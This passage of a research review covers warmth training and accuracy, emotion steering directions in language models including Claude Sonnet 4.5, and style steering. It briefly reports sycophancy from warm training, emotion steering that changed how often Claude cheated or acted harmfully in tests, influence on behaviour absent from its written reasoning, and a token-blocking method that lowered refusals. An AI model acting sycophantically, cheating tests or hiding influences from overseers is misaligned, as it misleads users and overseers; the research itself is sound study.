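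In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added a control with no change of tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues used.

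| Model | Trivia: original / warm | Misconceptions: original / warm | Medical: original / warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2 / −6 | −9 / −9 | −2 / −3 |
| Qwen3-8B | −5 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −14 / −5 | −3 / −2 | −10 / −9 |

The average loss was 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause of the loss is the mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, not warmth.

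The experiment by Shi and colleagues shows that this kind of training can do harm without any change of tone, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. They used about ten times as many conversations, which may have caused more general damage. Their misconception and medical tests were also multiple-choice, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write open-ended answers. Only the trivia test was open-ended in both studies, and there warm training lowered Llama's and Qwen's scores by four points more than neutral training did, although DeepSeek showed the opposite. Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test couldn't detect much of an increase, because Llama resisted the user's view only 3.7 per cent of the time even before training.

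A second experiment in the same paper had more mixed results. Shi and colleagues built 4,803 training examples from tasks similar to the tests. Training on warm replies to these left Llama's and DeepSeek's accuracy on trivia and misconceptions unchanged, so a model can become warmer without losing accuracy on those questions. But all three models scored lower on a test of whether they contradict their stated beliefs under pressure, with Llama falling from 0.50 to 0.27. When the training replies used a tone suited to each task, Llama fell only to 0.42, and the other two models also did better than with uniform warmth. The test has only 125 items, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

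### Asking for warmth in a prompt

Users can also ask a model to be warm without training it. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the original models similar warmth instructions in a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that applies to the whole conversation. Accuracy also fell, but the drops were smaller and less consistent than after training. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B, came when users stated false beliefs.

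Shi and colleagues found that the effect of such a prompt depends on the model and the task. The prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia accuracy from 73 to 62 per cent. It halved Llama 8B's medical reasoning score but raised its mathematics score from 39 to 65 per cent, perhaps because the detailed prompt encouraged the model to work through the problem. A prompt that asked for warmth only in response to emotional content kept GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score within about one point of the baseline.

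The warmth prompts also told the model to acknowledge and validate the user's feelings, which goes beyond tone. If someone writes that they feel down and think the Earth is flat, the model has to validate the feeling but not the belief. Some of the extra agreement may come from the model failing to separate the two. A prompt that asked only for friendly wording would be a fairer test of tone.

### Where the link could come from

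One explanation is that models learned to link warmth with agreement from human writing, where the two may occur together because people often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship. The prompt results offer some support for this. A warmth prompt can increase errors without new training, so the link must already exist in some models.

The link may instead have come from later training. The warm rewrites may have introduced it directly, since GPT-4o was told to validate feelings when writing them, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked only a sample of 50. Ordinary assistant training may also have created the link earlier, if people rating chatbot replies preferred warm agreement to correction.

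Research on sycophancy in general suggests that removing a few bad training examples would not be enough. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) studied training on pairs of better and worse replies. Sycophancy grew with the amount of data, and leaving out more than 70 per cent of one large dataset did not reduce it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) found that such pairs were not consistently more sycophantic than the example replies used in an earlier stage of training.

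All the models in the warmth studies had already been through assistant training, so the results can't separate its influence from that of human writing. Researchers could repeat the warmth training on models that have learned only to predict text. They could also train models on replies that are warm but disagree with the user, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest getting from skilled therapists. If a modest number of such replies removed the extra errors, that would show that training can undo the link between warmth and those errors, whatever its origin.

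### Can tone change without content?

Tone can sometimes change while the main facts stay the same, as in the library example. But some words convey both tone and content, so no editor could change the tone without also changing the content. Removing "perhaps" makes a sentence sound more confident and also makes its claim stronger. Replacing an insult with neutral wording can hide both what the writer feels and whom they blame.

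The warmth results show a different problem, since a friendly reply can still name the capital of France correctly. Opening a warm reply with "You're right" may make the model more likely to continue by agreeing, whatever answer it would otherwise have given, though this has not been established. To test this, researchers could have the original model write a plain answer and then make it warmer. If most of the extra errors disappeared, the problem would lie in producing tone and content together.

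Developers therefore can't assume that changing a model's tone leaves its answers unchanged. They need to repeat the accuracy tests after changing the tone, and include conversations with users who are sad or mistaken. Standard tests of knowledge and mathematics missed most of the damage that Ibrahim and colleagues found. To check a single edited text, a reader can compare its claims, reasons and hedges with those in the original, one by one.

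## Emotion directions inside models

To use activation steering on emotional writing, researchers must first find a direction for each emotion. If shifting the activations along the sadness direction makes the text sadder, the model has some internal quantity that affects how sad its writing is.

### Finding a direction and adding it

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, developed a simple way to find such directions. Earlier researchers had compared a model's activations for single pairs of words, such as "love" and "hate". Konen and colleagues compared averages over many texts:

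1. Collect texts that express the target emotion and texts that express other emotions.
2. Run each text through the model and record the activations at each layer.
3. Average the activations for each emotion.
4. Subtract the average for the other emotions from the average for the target emotion.

If t is the target emotion, c₁ to cₛ are the s other emotions, and ā is the average of the activations for an emotion, then the direction at a given layer is:

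v(t) = ā(t) − [ā(c₁) + … + ā(cₛ)] / s

To steer the model, a program adds a multiple of this direction to the activations a each time the model produces a token:

new a = a + λ × v(t)

The strength λ controls how far the activations move. At 0 nothing changes, and a negative value pushes them the other way.

The model that Konen and colleagues used has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose these two activations average (4, 1) for joyful texts, (1, 2) for sad texts and (1, 6) for angry texts.

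- The average for the other emotions is (1, 4), so the direction for joy is (4 − 1, 1 − 4) = (3, −3).
- At some point while the model is writing, its activations are (2, 3). With λ = 0.2, the program adds (0.6, −0.6), which gives (2.6, 2.4).

The same direction can also be used as a probe to measure joy. Multiplying each activation by the matching component of the direction, adding the products and dividing by the direction's length (4.24) gives the activations' position along it. This is (6 − 9) / 4.24 = −0.71 before steering and (7.8 − 7.2) / 4.24 = 0.14 afterwards.

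The averages also capture anything else the texts for one emotion have in common. Konen and colleagues built a direction for positive sentiment from restaurant reviews and used it to steer a description of a family's day in 1980. The steered description was cheerful but largely about breakfast, lunch and dinner.

They tested the method on Alpaca-7B, an early open model, by changing the activations at three of its 33 layers. Answers to 49 open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of art, moved towards the target emotion, according to automatic classifiers. Answers to 50 factual questions hardly changed, probably because a question like "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" leaves little room for emotion. Strong steering could also make the text incoherent, as when a description of a fictional character, steered towards sadness, turned into "sadly sadly sadly".

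### Human ratings of steered text

Classifiers can't measure whether people notice the change. In January 2026, Diallo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, where Konen and colleagues had also worked, published a test with human readers. They used a version of Llama 3 8B modified to refuse less, because it responded better to steering than the standard version in preliminary tests. They computed directions for six emotions from about 54,000 Reddit comments and added them at every layer, at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35.

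The model responded to 19 prompts, and 190 participants provided more than 7,000 ratings. Each participant read the 48 texts for one prompt and rated each text from 0 to 7 on how strongly it conveyed each of the six emotions and how comprehensible it was. The instructions were to rate the emotion in the text, so the ratings measure perceived emotion and not what the readers felt.

| Strength | Disgust: intensity / comprehensibility | Fear: intensity / comprehensibility | Anger: intensity / comprehensibility |
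|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 / 5.83 | 0.85 / 5.79 | 0.91 / 5.91 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 / 5.70 | 2.17 / 5.69 | 1.63 / 5.66 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 / 4.66 | 4.03 / 5.22 | 2.95 / 5.16 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 / 2.77 | 4.80 / 4.11 | 3.10 / 4.10 |

Disgust had the largest increase, from 0.75 to 4.86, but the texts that scored 4.86 were hard to understand. Sadness rose from 1.35 to 3.68, and joy rose from 2.57 to a peak of 4.63 at a strength of 0.30. Joy started higher because the model's ordinary text already sounded fairly joyful.

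Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15, which leaves comprehensibility almost intact, but at that strength disgust and fear reached only about 2 out of 7. The effect size of 0.616 for disgust, which their abstract reports alongside this recommendation, measures how much disgust ratings differed between target emotions across all strengths. The effect size for strength itself was 0.291. For fear, 0.25 looks like a better compromise, since it almost doubled the intensity reached at 0.15 and lowered comprehensibility by about half a point.

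Surprise changed little, going from 1.47 to 1.18. A shortage of examples doesn't explain this, because the researchers had 5,839 comments for surprise and fewer than 900 each for disgust and fear. Readers also disagreed about which texts were surprising. The average of ten readers' ratings had a reliability of 0.28, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the other emotions. Surprise may depend more on an unexpected event than on tone.

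Steering towards one unpleasant emotion also increased others. At a strength of 0.25, steering towards anger raised perceived disgust from 0.70 to 2.57 and sadness from 1.24 to 1.98. Steering towards disgust raised anger from 1.00 to 2.97. The bundle hypothesis predicts side effects like these, but anger and disgust also overlap in meaning. An automatic classifier missed most of this overlap, partly because its emotion scores had to add up to 1.

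Steering changed the content as well as the emotion. Asked to describe a typical day for a family in the 1980s, the unsteered model wrote about bacon, board games and *The Cosby Show*. The model steered towards anger wrote about children who wear the same clothes every day and a mother who can't afford a washing machine. The narrator doesn't sound angry, but the circumstances might make a reader angry. Because the prompts asked for new text, the experiment doesn't show whether steering could make an existing paragraph angrier without changing its claims.

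### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, is the largest study of emotion directions. It examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model than those in the German experiments.

Researchers had Claude write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, including "calm", "desperate" and "brooding". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. It was told not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion indirectly. In one story, a nervous character waits outside a coach's office, wiping sweaty palms on their jeans.

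The researchers ran the stories back through Claude and averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average across all emotions from the average for each emotion. Konen and colleagues used essentially the same calculation, but with labelled comments instead of generated stories.

They also tried to remove influences unrelated to emotion. They generated dialogues with no emotional content and found the main directions that together accounted for half of the variation in Claude's activations between them. They then removed those components from the emotion directions. In the two-number example, if neutral texts varied only in the second number, this step would turn the joy direction (3, −3) into (3, 0). The main findings were similar without this step, and the researchers think some unwanted influences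 probably remain.

To check the directions, Sofroniew and colleagues measured them on 12 messages that imply an emotion without naming it. "My daughter just took her first steps today!" activated the direction for "happy", and a message about a dog's death activated "sad". But some of these messages contain words that hint at the emotion, such as "I feel terrible" in the one meant to suggest guilt and "grateful" in the one meant to suggest love.

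A stricter test changed only a number in the user's message. The user says they have taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose from safe to dangerous, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less active. In another version, the user says they feel "really great" and asks for more Tylenol. In the later layers, the "terrified" direction was more active at a dose of 8,000 mg than at 1,000 mg, even though the rest of the cheerful message was the same.

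Two other tests also show that context matters:

- A user says that their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately and then describes an anniversary party. The description is the same in both versions, but in the later layers "happy" stayed more active while Claude processed the version with "good".
- When a user said they were not feeling an emotion, the early layers responded to the emotion word much as if they were feeling it. By the late layers, the activity had dropped to nearly zero.

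In the painkiller result, Claude's activations changed with the danger to the user, even though the user was writing happily. The direction is therefore broader than emotional style, since it also responds to events that would normally frighten someone. A writer needs that kind of knowledge to make a text frightening through its details, without adding words like "terrifying".

### From activations to output

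The directions also help predict the emotion of Claude's reply. The researchers measured them for eight user messages. Measurements taken just before Claude began its reply correlated at 0.87 with those taken during the reply's first 20 tokens, compared with 0.59 for measurements taken at the end of the user's message. So by the time Claude started writing, the measurements had shifted towards the emotion of its reply, which could differ from the user's.

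To test whether the directions affect Claude's choices, the researchers listed 64 activities, from being "trusted with something important" to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose between every pair and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction tended to score lower (−0.74).

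They then steered Claude while it read only half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had previously chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose that activity about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 emotions. For each one, they compared the probe's original correlation with Claude's preferences to the effect of steering on those preferences. The two correlated at 0.85, so the directions that predicted Claude's preferences were largely the ones that changed them. I would not read this as 35 separate effects, because a single difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions could produce most of the correlation. Steering may also have changed how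 Claude understood an activity, for example by making it seem more hostile, rather than changing Claude's attitude to the same activity.

Sofroniew and colleagues also found that steering with some emotions changed how often Claude cheated or behaved harmfully in tests.

The researchers also compared Claude before and after its training as an assistant, using both neutral and emotionally difficult questions. This training made the directions for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" more active just before Claude's replies, and those for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful" less active. The changes were similar for both kinds of question, with a correlation of 0.90.

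This suggests that Claude already represented strong emotions before its assistant training, which then made the more expressive emotions less active. Trained reluctance therefore seems a more likely reason than a missing representation for models writing less emotional text than people request. But the researchers measured Claude as it prepared to answer in its own voice, and it might behave differently when a user asks it to write a furious speech for someone else.

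### Whose emotion it is, and whether it shows

When a friendly assistant answers an angry user, the model has to represent two emotions at once. To see how Claude does this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the two speakers felt different things. They found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. The two directions for each emotion were nearly at right angles, so adding one should have little direct effect on a measurement of the other.

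Neither set of directions is specific to Claude. The directions for the user's emotion during the user's turn were very similar to those for the assistant's emotion during the assistant's turn, and they stayed similar when the researchers renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2". The directions from the original stories were closer to the set for the current speaker. Directions that apply to whoever is speaking would be useful for writing fiction, where a model has to give each character's lines their own emotion.

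The directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. If Claude writes a sad character's lines and then returns to answering the user, the active emotion can change with the speaker. The model can still recover an earlier emotion from the preceding text.

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state that a character might hide. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a speaker had, using dialogues in which speakers expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On new dialogues of the same kinds, it identified hidden emotions correctly 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent by chance. But when they applied it to ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little recognisable emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues.

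Steering gave better evidence that an emotion can affect behaviour without appearing in the text. In one programming task, steering towards "desperate" changed how Claude solved the problem, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" had a similar effect on the solution, but the reasoning included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Readers who rate the emotion in a text could therefore miss some effects of steering.

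### The valence-arousal plane

In Claude, the directions for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, point in similar ways, while those for joy and sadness are roughly opposite. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main line of variation among the 171 directions correlated with human ratings of valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, at 0.81. The second correlated with ratings of arousal, or intensity, at 0.66. Together, the two account for 41 per cent of the variation. The remaining 59 per cent is consistent with Claude also distinguishing between emotions such as fear and anger, which are both unpleasant and intense.

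Smaller models show a similar layout. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* found a significant match with human ratings of valence and arousal in 17 of Mistral-7B's 32 layers, including all of the last 14. Sofroniew and colleagues also cite work by Wu and colleagues in which emotional features inside models predicted how people rate words in several languages, which suggests that the layout is not limited to English vocabulary. But predicting word ratings is an easier test than using a direction found in one language to change the tone of a paragraph in another.

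Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, tested whether valence and arousal can be steered separately. They computed directions for 27 emotions in Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, and asked each model to rate each emotion's name for valence and arousal. They found the two axes in the activations that best reproduced those ratings. On the resulting plane, the emotions formed a rough circle, like the one psychologists use to describe human emotions.

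Sun and colleagues found that Llama's valence direction matched people's ratings much better than its arousal direction did. Across 44,728 English words, the correlation between a word's position along the direction and people's ratings was 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. This may be because a single word carries little information about arousal, which depends more on the situation.

They then steered Llama along each line as it answered 130 neutral prompts. An automatic scorer rated the output from 1 to 5.

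| Strong steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Higher valence | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Lower valence | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Higher arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| Lower arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

Steering could change arousal without changing valence, as the separable-attribute hypothesis predicts, but it could not change valence alone. Steering towards more pleasant text raised arousal almost as much as steering towards arousal itself.

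This side effect matches the link in humans between strong valence and high arousal. The models that Fazzi and colleagues prompted did not show this link. The side effect therefore supports the bundle hypothesis, although automatic scores are less reliable for arousal than for valence.

### Incoherence when steering towards anger

Strong steering damages text more for some emotions than for others. In the experiment by Diallo and colleagues, steering towards anger at full strength lowered comprehensibility from 5.91 to 4.10. Steering towards fear left it at 4.11, but readers rated the frightening texts at 4.80 for fear and the angry texts at only 3.10 for anger. The anger rating had peaked at 3.36 at a slightly lower strength, so the last increase made the texts less clear without making them angrier.

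Sun and colleagues saw a related problem with unpleasant emotion in general. At their highest steering strength, 84 to 94 per cent of Llama's outputs were abnormal when they steered towards lower valence, compared with 29 to 71 per cent when they steered along the arousal line. At less than half that strength, below 2 per cent were abnormal. These percentages come from tests of whether the model refuses requests, so they may not apply exactly to the neutral prompts. Still, some of the large fall in valence in the table may come from broken text instead of well-written unpleasant text.

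Very strong steering towards anger seemed to disrupt Claude's planning. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded this from reading transcripts in which the model acted on impulse and gave up its own advantage. A measure of fluency would not detect this kind of failure, which is different from producing text that readers can't follow.

Strong steering may make the text incoherent because it pushes the activations outside the range the model normally produces, where the later layers no longer work properly. The model could still have a good representation of anger. The direction calculated from the averages may be slightly wrong, or anger may require different changes at different points in a sentence, while steering adds the same numbers at every token.

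Strengths from different studies are not comparable. Diallo and colleagues multiplied the raw difference between averages and applied it at every layer, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues expressed strength relative to the typical size of the activations. Sun and colleagues needed about seven times as much strength to change the behaviour of the Qwen3 models as to change Llama's. To compare emotions more fairly, researchers could adjust the strength until the texts were equally comprehensible, then ask readers how intense the emotion was.

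### Could word associations explain the directions?

The layout of the emotion directions is weak evidence against the word-substitution hypothesis. Sofroniew and colleagues expected that a much simpler model of word meanings might produce a similar layout.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) tested how much simple word associations could account for. It used static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Barenholtz represented each story by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order and context. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released their full set of stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories covering 12 emotions, which another researcher had generated from the same instructions with a smaller model.

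Barenholtz then built emotion directions from these averages and tested them on stories about new topics. The directions identified the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for random guessing. Even directions built only from the names of the emotions were right 28 to 33 per cent of the time.

Banning the name of an emotion and its synonyms doesn't remove the words that usually accompany it. In one of Claude's stories about desperation, a man faces arrest after losing his job and his wife, and the vocabulary alone would suggest an unhappy story. Barenholtz's result means that success in recognising emotions in such stories can't show that Claude represents emotions more abstractly.

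The painkiller test is harder to explain with averaged word vectors, because the wording hardly changes. To respond correctly, Claude has to combine the number with the drug's name to work out that the dose is dangerous. Averaged word vectors would also have trouble with "not", since adding one common word barely changes an average. Barenholtz accepts that static vectors can't test the graded scenarios or the steering experiments, and considers these the most likely place to find evidence about the model itself.

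These results are evidence that Claude doesn't recognise emotion only from a fixed list of words. They are weaker evidence about how it writes, because a direction could respond to subtle situations when Claude reads but mainly make emotional words more likely when it writes. The words that Claude's "sad" direction promotes most include "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and Alpaca's "sadly sadly sadly" looks like an extreme case of the same effect. But the angry account of the 1980s family never uses the word "angry" and creates its effect by describing poverty and exhaustion, although this is one example that the researchers chose.

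Sun and colleagues propose that steering works largely through particular words, but their main evidence is about refusals. They identified 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying, such as "can't" and "Here". When they stopped the model from updating the scores for these tokens as it wrote, the refusal rate fell from 86.5 to 26.0 per cent. Doing the same to 21 random tokens had no effect. When mild steering had made refusals more common, blocking updates for the original 21 tokens lowered the rate from 90.0 to 44.0 per cent.

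Researchers could run a similar experiment on emotional writing by steering a model towards sadness, preventing any increase in the probability of listed sad words, and asking readers to rate how sad the text is. If readers still found the text sadder, the direction would have to do more than promote those words.

### What a direction does not establish

An emotion direction is not evidence that a model feels anything. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the Claude study for general readers, says the results don't tell us whether language models have feelings or subjective experiences. Claude uses the same kind of direction for its own replies, for the user and for fictional characters. A novelist can likewise represent a character's grief well enough to write about it without grieving. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026)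 similarly concludes that the strongest current evidence is about "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions".

Successful steering shows that changing the activations along an emotion direction is enough to change the output, but not that the direction is the only mechanism behind an emotional text. The model could have other ways to produce the same tone, and it may use one of them when it follows a written request. Claude has at least two directions for each emotion, depending on who is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the emotion directions as one influence among many on the behaviour they studied. Sun and colleagues explain the effects of steering in terms of words, but they similarly note that steering might also affect how a model plans or which parts of the text it attends to.

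## Do written requests use the same directions?

Steering a model towards joy doesn't show that the request "make this joyful" works through the same direction. To find out, researchers have to measure how the written request changes the activations and compare that change with the one steering produces.

### A request as a change in activations

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, developed a way to make this measurement. They give the model a prompt that includes a request, such as an instruction to flatter the user, and save the reply. They then run that reply through the model twice, once after the prompt with the request and once after the same prompt without it. The words of the reply are identical both times, so any difference in the activations comes from the request. For token i of the reply:

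Δᵢ = aᵢ (with the request) − aᵢ (without the request)

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. A written request would be equivalent to this if two assumptions held:

1. All the differences lie along one direction z, so that Δᵢ = cᵢ × z, where cᵢ is the strength at token i.
2. The strength is the same at every token, so that cᵢ is always equal to some constant c.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and the request is to sound joyful. The request changes them by (4, 0) at one word and by (0.2, 0) at the next. Both changes lie along the same line, so the first assumption holds, but they differ in size, so the second fails. Steering with the average, (2.1, 0), changes the activations about half as much as the request does at the first word, and more than ten times as much at the second. If the request changed them by (0, 3) at a third word, the first assumption would fail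 too.

The second assumption clearly fails in real models. When Heyman and Vandeputte asked Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the request changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The largest changes tended to come at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering. The changes were similarly uneven for other traits and models. This could explain some of the incoherent text that strong steering produces, since a constant vector also changes the activations at tokens where a request would barely change them.

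### How well one direction can imitate a request

Heyman and Vandeputte then kept the first assumption and dropped the second. They trained a small function that sets the strength at each token from the activations already there:

cᵢ = max(0, w·aᵢ + b)

Training sets w, b and the direction z so that the steered activations come as close as possible to those the request produces. Within a layer, the direction stays fixed and only the strength varies.

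The experiment tested sycophancy, evil and hallucination (making things up). Another language model scored how strongly each trait came through, from 0 to 100. Because stronger steering also makes text less coherent, the table compares the methods at the coherence level the written request produced.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference, one layer, constant strength | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
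| Trained direction, one layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Trained direction, one layer, varying strength | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained directions, every layer, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained directions, every layer, varying strength | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written request | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength helped in all three models when the direction was applied in a single layer. When a trained direction was applied in every layer, constant strength did about as well as varying strength, and the imitation with varying strength beat the written request in all three models. A direction calculated from an average difference and applied in one layer did far worse. Most of the emotion studies also calculated their directions from average differences, so those directions may change the output but still poorly reproduce what a written request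 does.

Heyman and Vandeputte also compared the activations themselves:

relative error = ‖Δ(request) − Δ(steering)‖ / ‖Δ(request)‖

An error of 0 means that steering copied the request's effect exactly, and 1 means that it came no closer than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, steering one layer with constant strength gave an error above 1 in that layer. The error fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that those layers moved some of the effect to the tokens where a request would have put it. The best imitation steered every layer with varying strength and came much closer. From the tenth layer onward, it matched the request better than a differently worded request for the same trait did. However, the imitation was trained to minimise this kind of error, and nobody had adjusted the second request's wording to match the first.

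Imitating a written request with one direction per layer worked less well for instructions about format, such as writing in capital letters or dividing a reply into sections. Accuracy fell from 85.7 per cent with written instructions to 71.3 per cent with the imitation for Gemma 2 9B, and from 72.5 to 48.8 per cent for Phi-3 Mini. For several kinds of instruction, training barely brought the activations closer to those produced by the written request. Five of the 12 kinds also included a detail, such as the number of sections, that a single direction for "sections" can't specify.

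Accuracy usually rose when Heyman and Vandeputte trained the imitation to reproduce the model's output instead of its activations, reaching 69.0 per cent for Phi-3 Mini. But a model steered this way may produce the right output with different activations from those the request causes, so this version is weaker evidence of how the request works.

Steering also helped when the written instruction stayed in the prompt, raising Phi-3 Mini's accuracy from 72.5 to 89.8 per cent with a small loss of coherence. The instruction alone evidently hadn't produced the full effect possible. Similarly, Qwen3-8B used little of what it had available when asked to sound angry.

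These results make it plausible that a request for joy works mostly along one direction in each layer, with a strength that varies from token to token. However, the three traits were not emotions, and the trained directions came from requests, not from joyful texts. A direct test would record the differences that "make this joyful" produces and measure how much of them lies along an existing joy direction. Researchers could then remove that component while the model writes. If the rewrite lost most of its joy, the request would depend on that direction.

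### Single directions for eight styles

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, come closer to testing emotional requests. They also calculated their directions from written requests. They gave a model 10,000 instructions with and without a request for a style, and averaged the differences in its activations at the last token of the prompt, just before it replies. The eight styles in the main test were happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, Chinese and French, although the last two are languages rather than styles in the usual sense.

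Instead of adding the direction to the activations, Xu and Sheng changed the model's weights, the fixed numbers it uses to calculate activations. If W is a table of weights that writes a layer's results into the activations, and r is the style direction scaled to length 1, the edit is:

new W = W + α × r rᵀ W

This multiplies the component of the layer's output along r by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. If r is (1, 0) and α is 1.2, an output of (0.5, 2) becomes (1.1, 2), while an output of (0, 2) stays the same. The size of the change therefore varies from token to token, as it does with a written request.

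GPT-4o judged that 95 per cent of replies from the edited Llama 3 8B had the intended style, compared with 99 per cent of replies to a written request. Xu and Sheng describe the edit as having much higher adherence than written requests, but in their own figures its adherence is slightly lower. Still, the direction that a request for happiness creates was nearly enough to produce happy text without the request. The request may have other effects that would also have produced happy text.

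With the edit, overall quality was 7.13 out of 10, compared with 7.62 with the written request. The edit also lowered Llama's score on a test of truthful answers by 3.4 points, and its scores on other tests of knowledge and reasoning by less than one point. The drop in truthfulness resembles the loss of accuracy in models trained to sound warm.

Xu and Sheng also combined styles by adding their directions. The judge found the combined style in 95 per cent of replies for pessimistic and poetic, and in 92 per cent for poetic with emojis. Written requests for mixed styles reached only 75 per cent. But these results cover just two combinations, and the judge gave one yes-or-no verdict on each reply. It was told to say no only if the reply "clearly lacks" the style, so a poem with a faint touch of pessimism could pass.

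### Thirty-six styles, up to four at a time

A broader test gave less encouraging results. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) calculated directions for 36 style preferences in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B from each model's own replies with and without the style. They tuned the layer and strength separately for each direction.

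In both models, the ten most effective directions included those for formal tone, informal tone, bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. The ten least effective included those for rhyme, screenplay format, question-and-answer format, conditional sentences, third-person narration and the style of a tweet. Results for other styles depended on the model, with emojis working well in Qwen and onomatopoeia in Llama.

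Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for styles that affect the whole text and are common in the models' ordinary writing. This would help explain why their results differ from those of Xu and Sheng, who mostly studied broad styles. The seemingly conflicting results on poetry may also be compatible, since a reply can sound poetic without rhyming.

Many directions also worked less well on new tasks. Subbiah and colleagues tuned them on short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking, and then used them to steer emails and summaries. Second-person narration and sections with headings became much weaker in both models, while tweet style became much stronger. A different language model judged the new tasks on a different scale, so some of these changes may come from the judging.

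Subbiah and colleagues next steered with two directions at once. The table shows how much weaker the styles were, on average, than when they steered for each alone, and how coherent the text was. Both scales run from 0 to 100.

| Way of combining two directions | Qwen: loss / coherence | Llama: loss / coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Remove their overlap, then add | 28.5 / 36.8 | 15.7 / 56.0 |
| Use a different layer for each | 26.6 / 40.5 | 18.9 / 47.7 |
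| Average them at their tuned strengths | 29.9 / 47.9 | 19.9 / 65.0 |
| Scale to equal length and average, layer 16 | 40.1 / 97.0 | 25.7 / 94.5 |
| Scale to equal length and average, layer 20 | 20.1 / 75.9 | 22.7 / 87.6 |

Removing the overlap between two directions puts them at right angles, so pushing along one doesn't also push along the other. The text was still incoherent after this, which suggests that overlap wasn't the main problem. Two changes that are each harmless alone may disrupt later layers when combined, or the combined push may be too large.

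With four styles, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested styles. For the equal-length methods, this was partly because they added less of each direction. Subbiah and colleagues fixed the overall strength at about twice the length of a typical direction and then averaged the directions, so they added each direction at about its typical length with two styles, but at only half that with four. Coherence rose as they added styles, which is consistent with each direction being weaker. A higher overall strength might have restored some of the styles, though the methods that didn't weaken the directions in this way produced incoherent text.

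### The style of an author

An author's style combines many habits, so it should be hard to capture with a single direction. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026), Tran, Bao and Carpuat divide style into aspects such as tone, vocabulary, syntax, perspective, structure and figurative language. They take a sample of an author's writing and have a model rewrite it with one aspect reversed, for example by making figurative language literal. They then subtract the rewrite's activations from those of text in the author's style to get a direction for that aspect.

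For 15 authors, the directions for different aspects were all broadly similar. After Tran and colleagues removed the part that the directions shared, 60 per cent of pairs pointed in partly opposite ways. What remained of the directions was large, averaging 63 per cent of the original length.

Both findings should be treated with some caution. The shared part may reflect the model that wrote the rewrites, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, because every comparison sets the author's style against that model's paraphrase. Subtracting the shared part also creates some of the conflict, because the remaining vectors must add up to roughly zero and so can't all point the same way.

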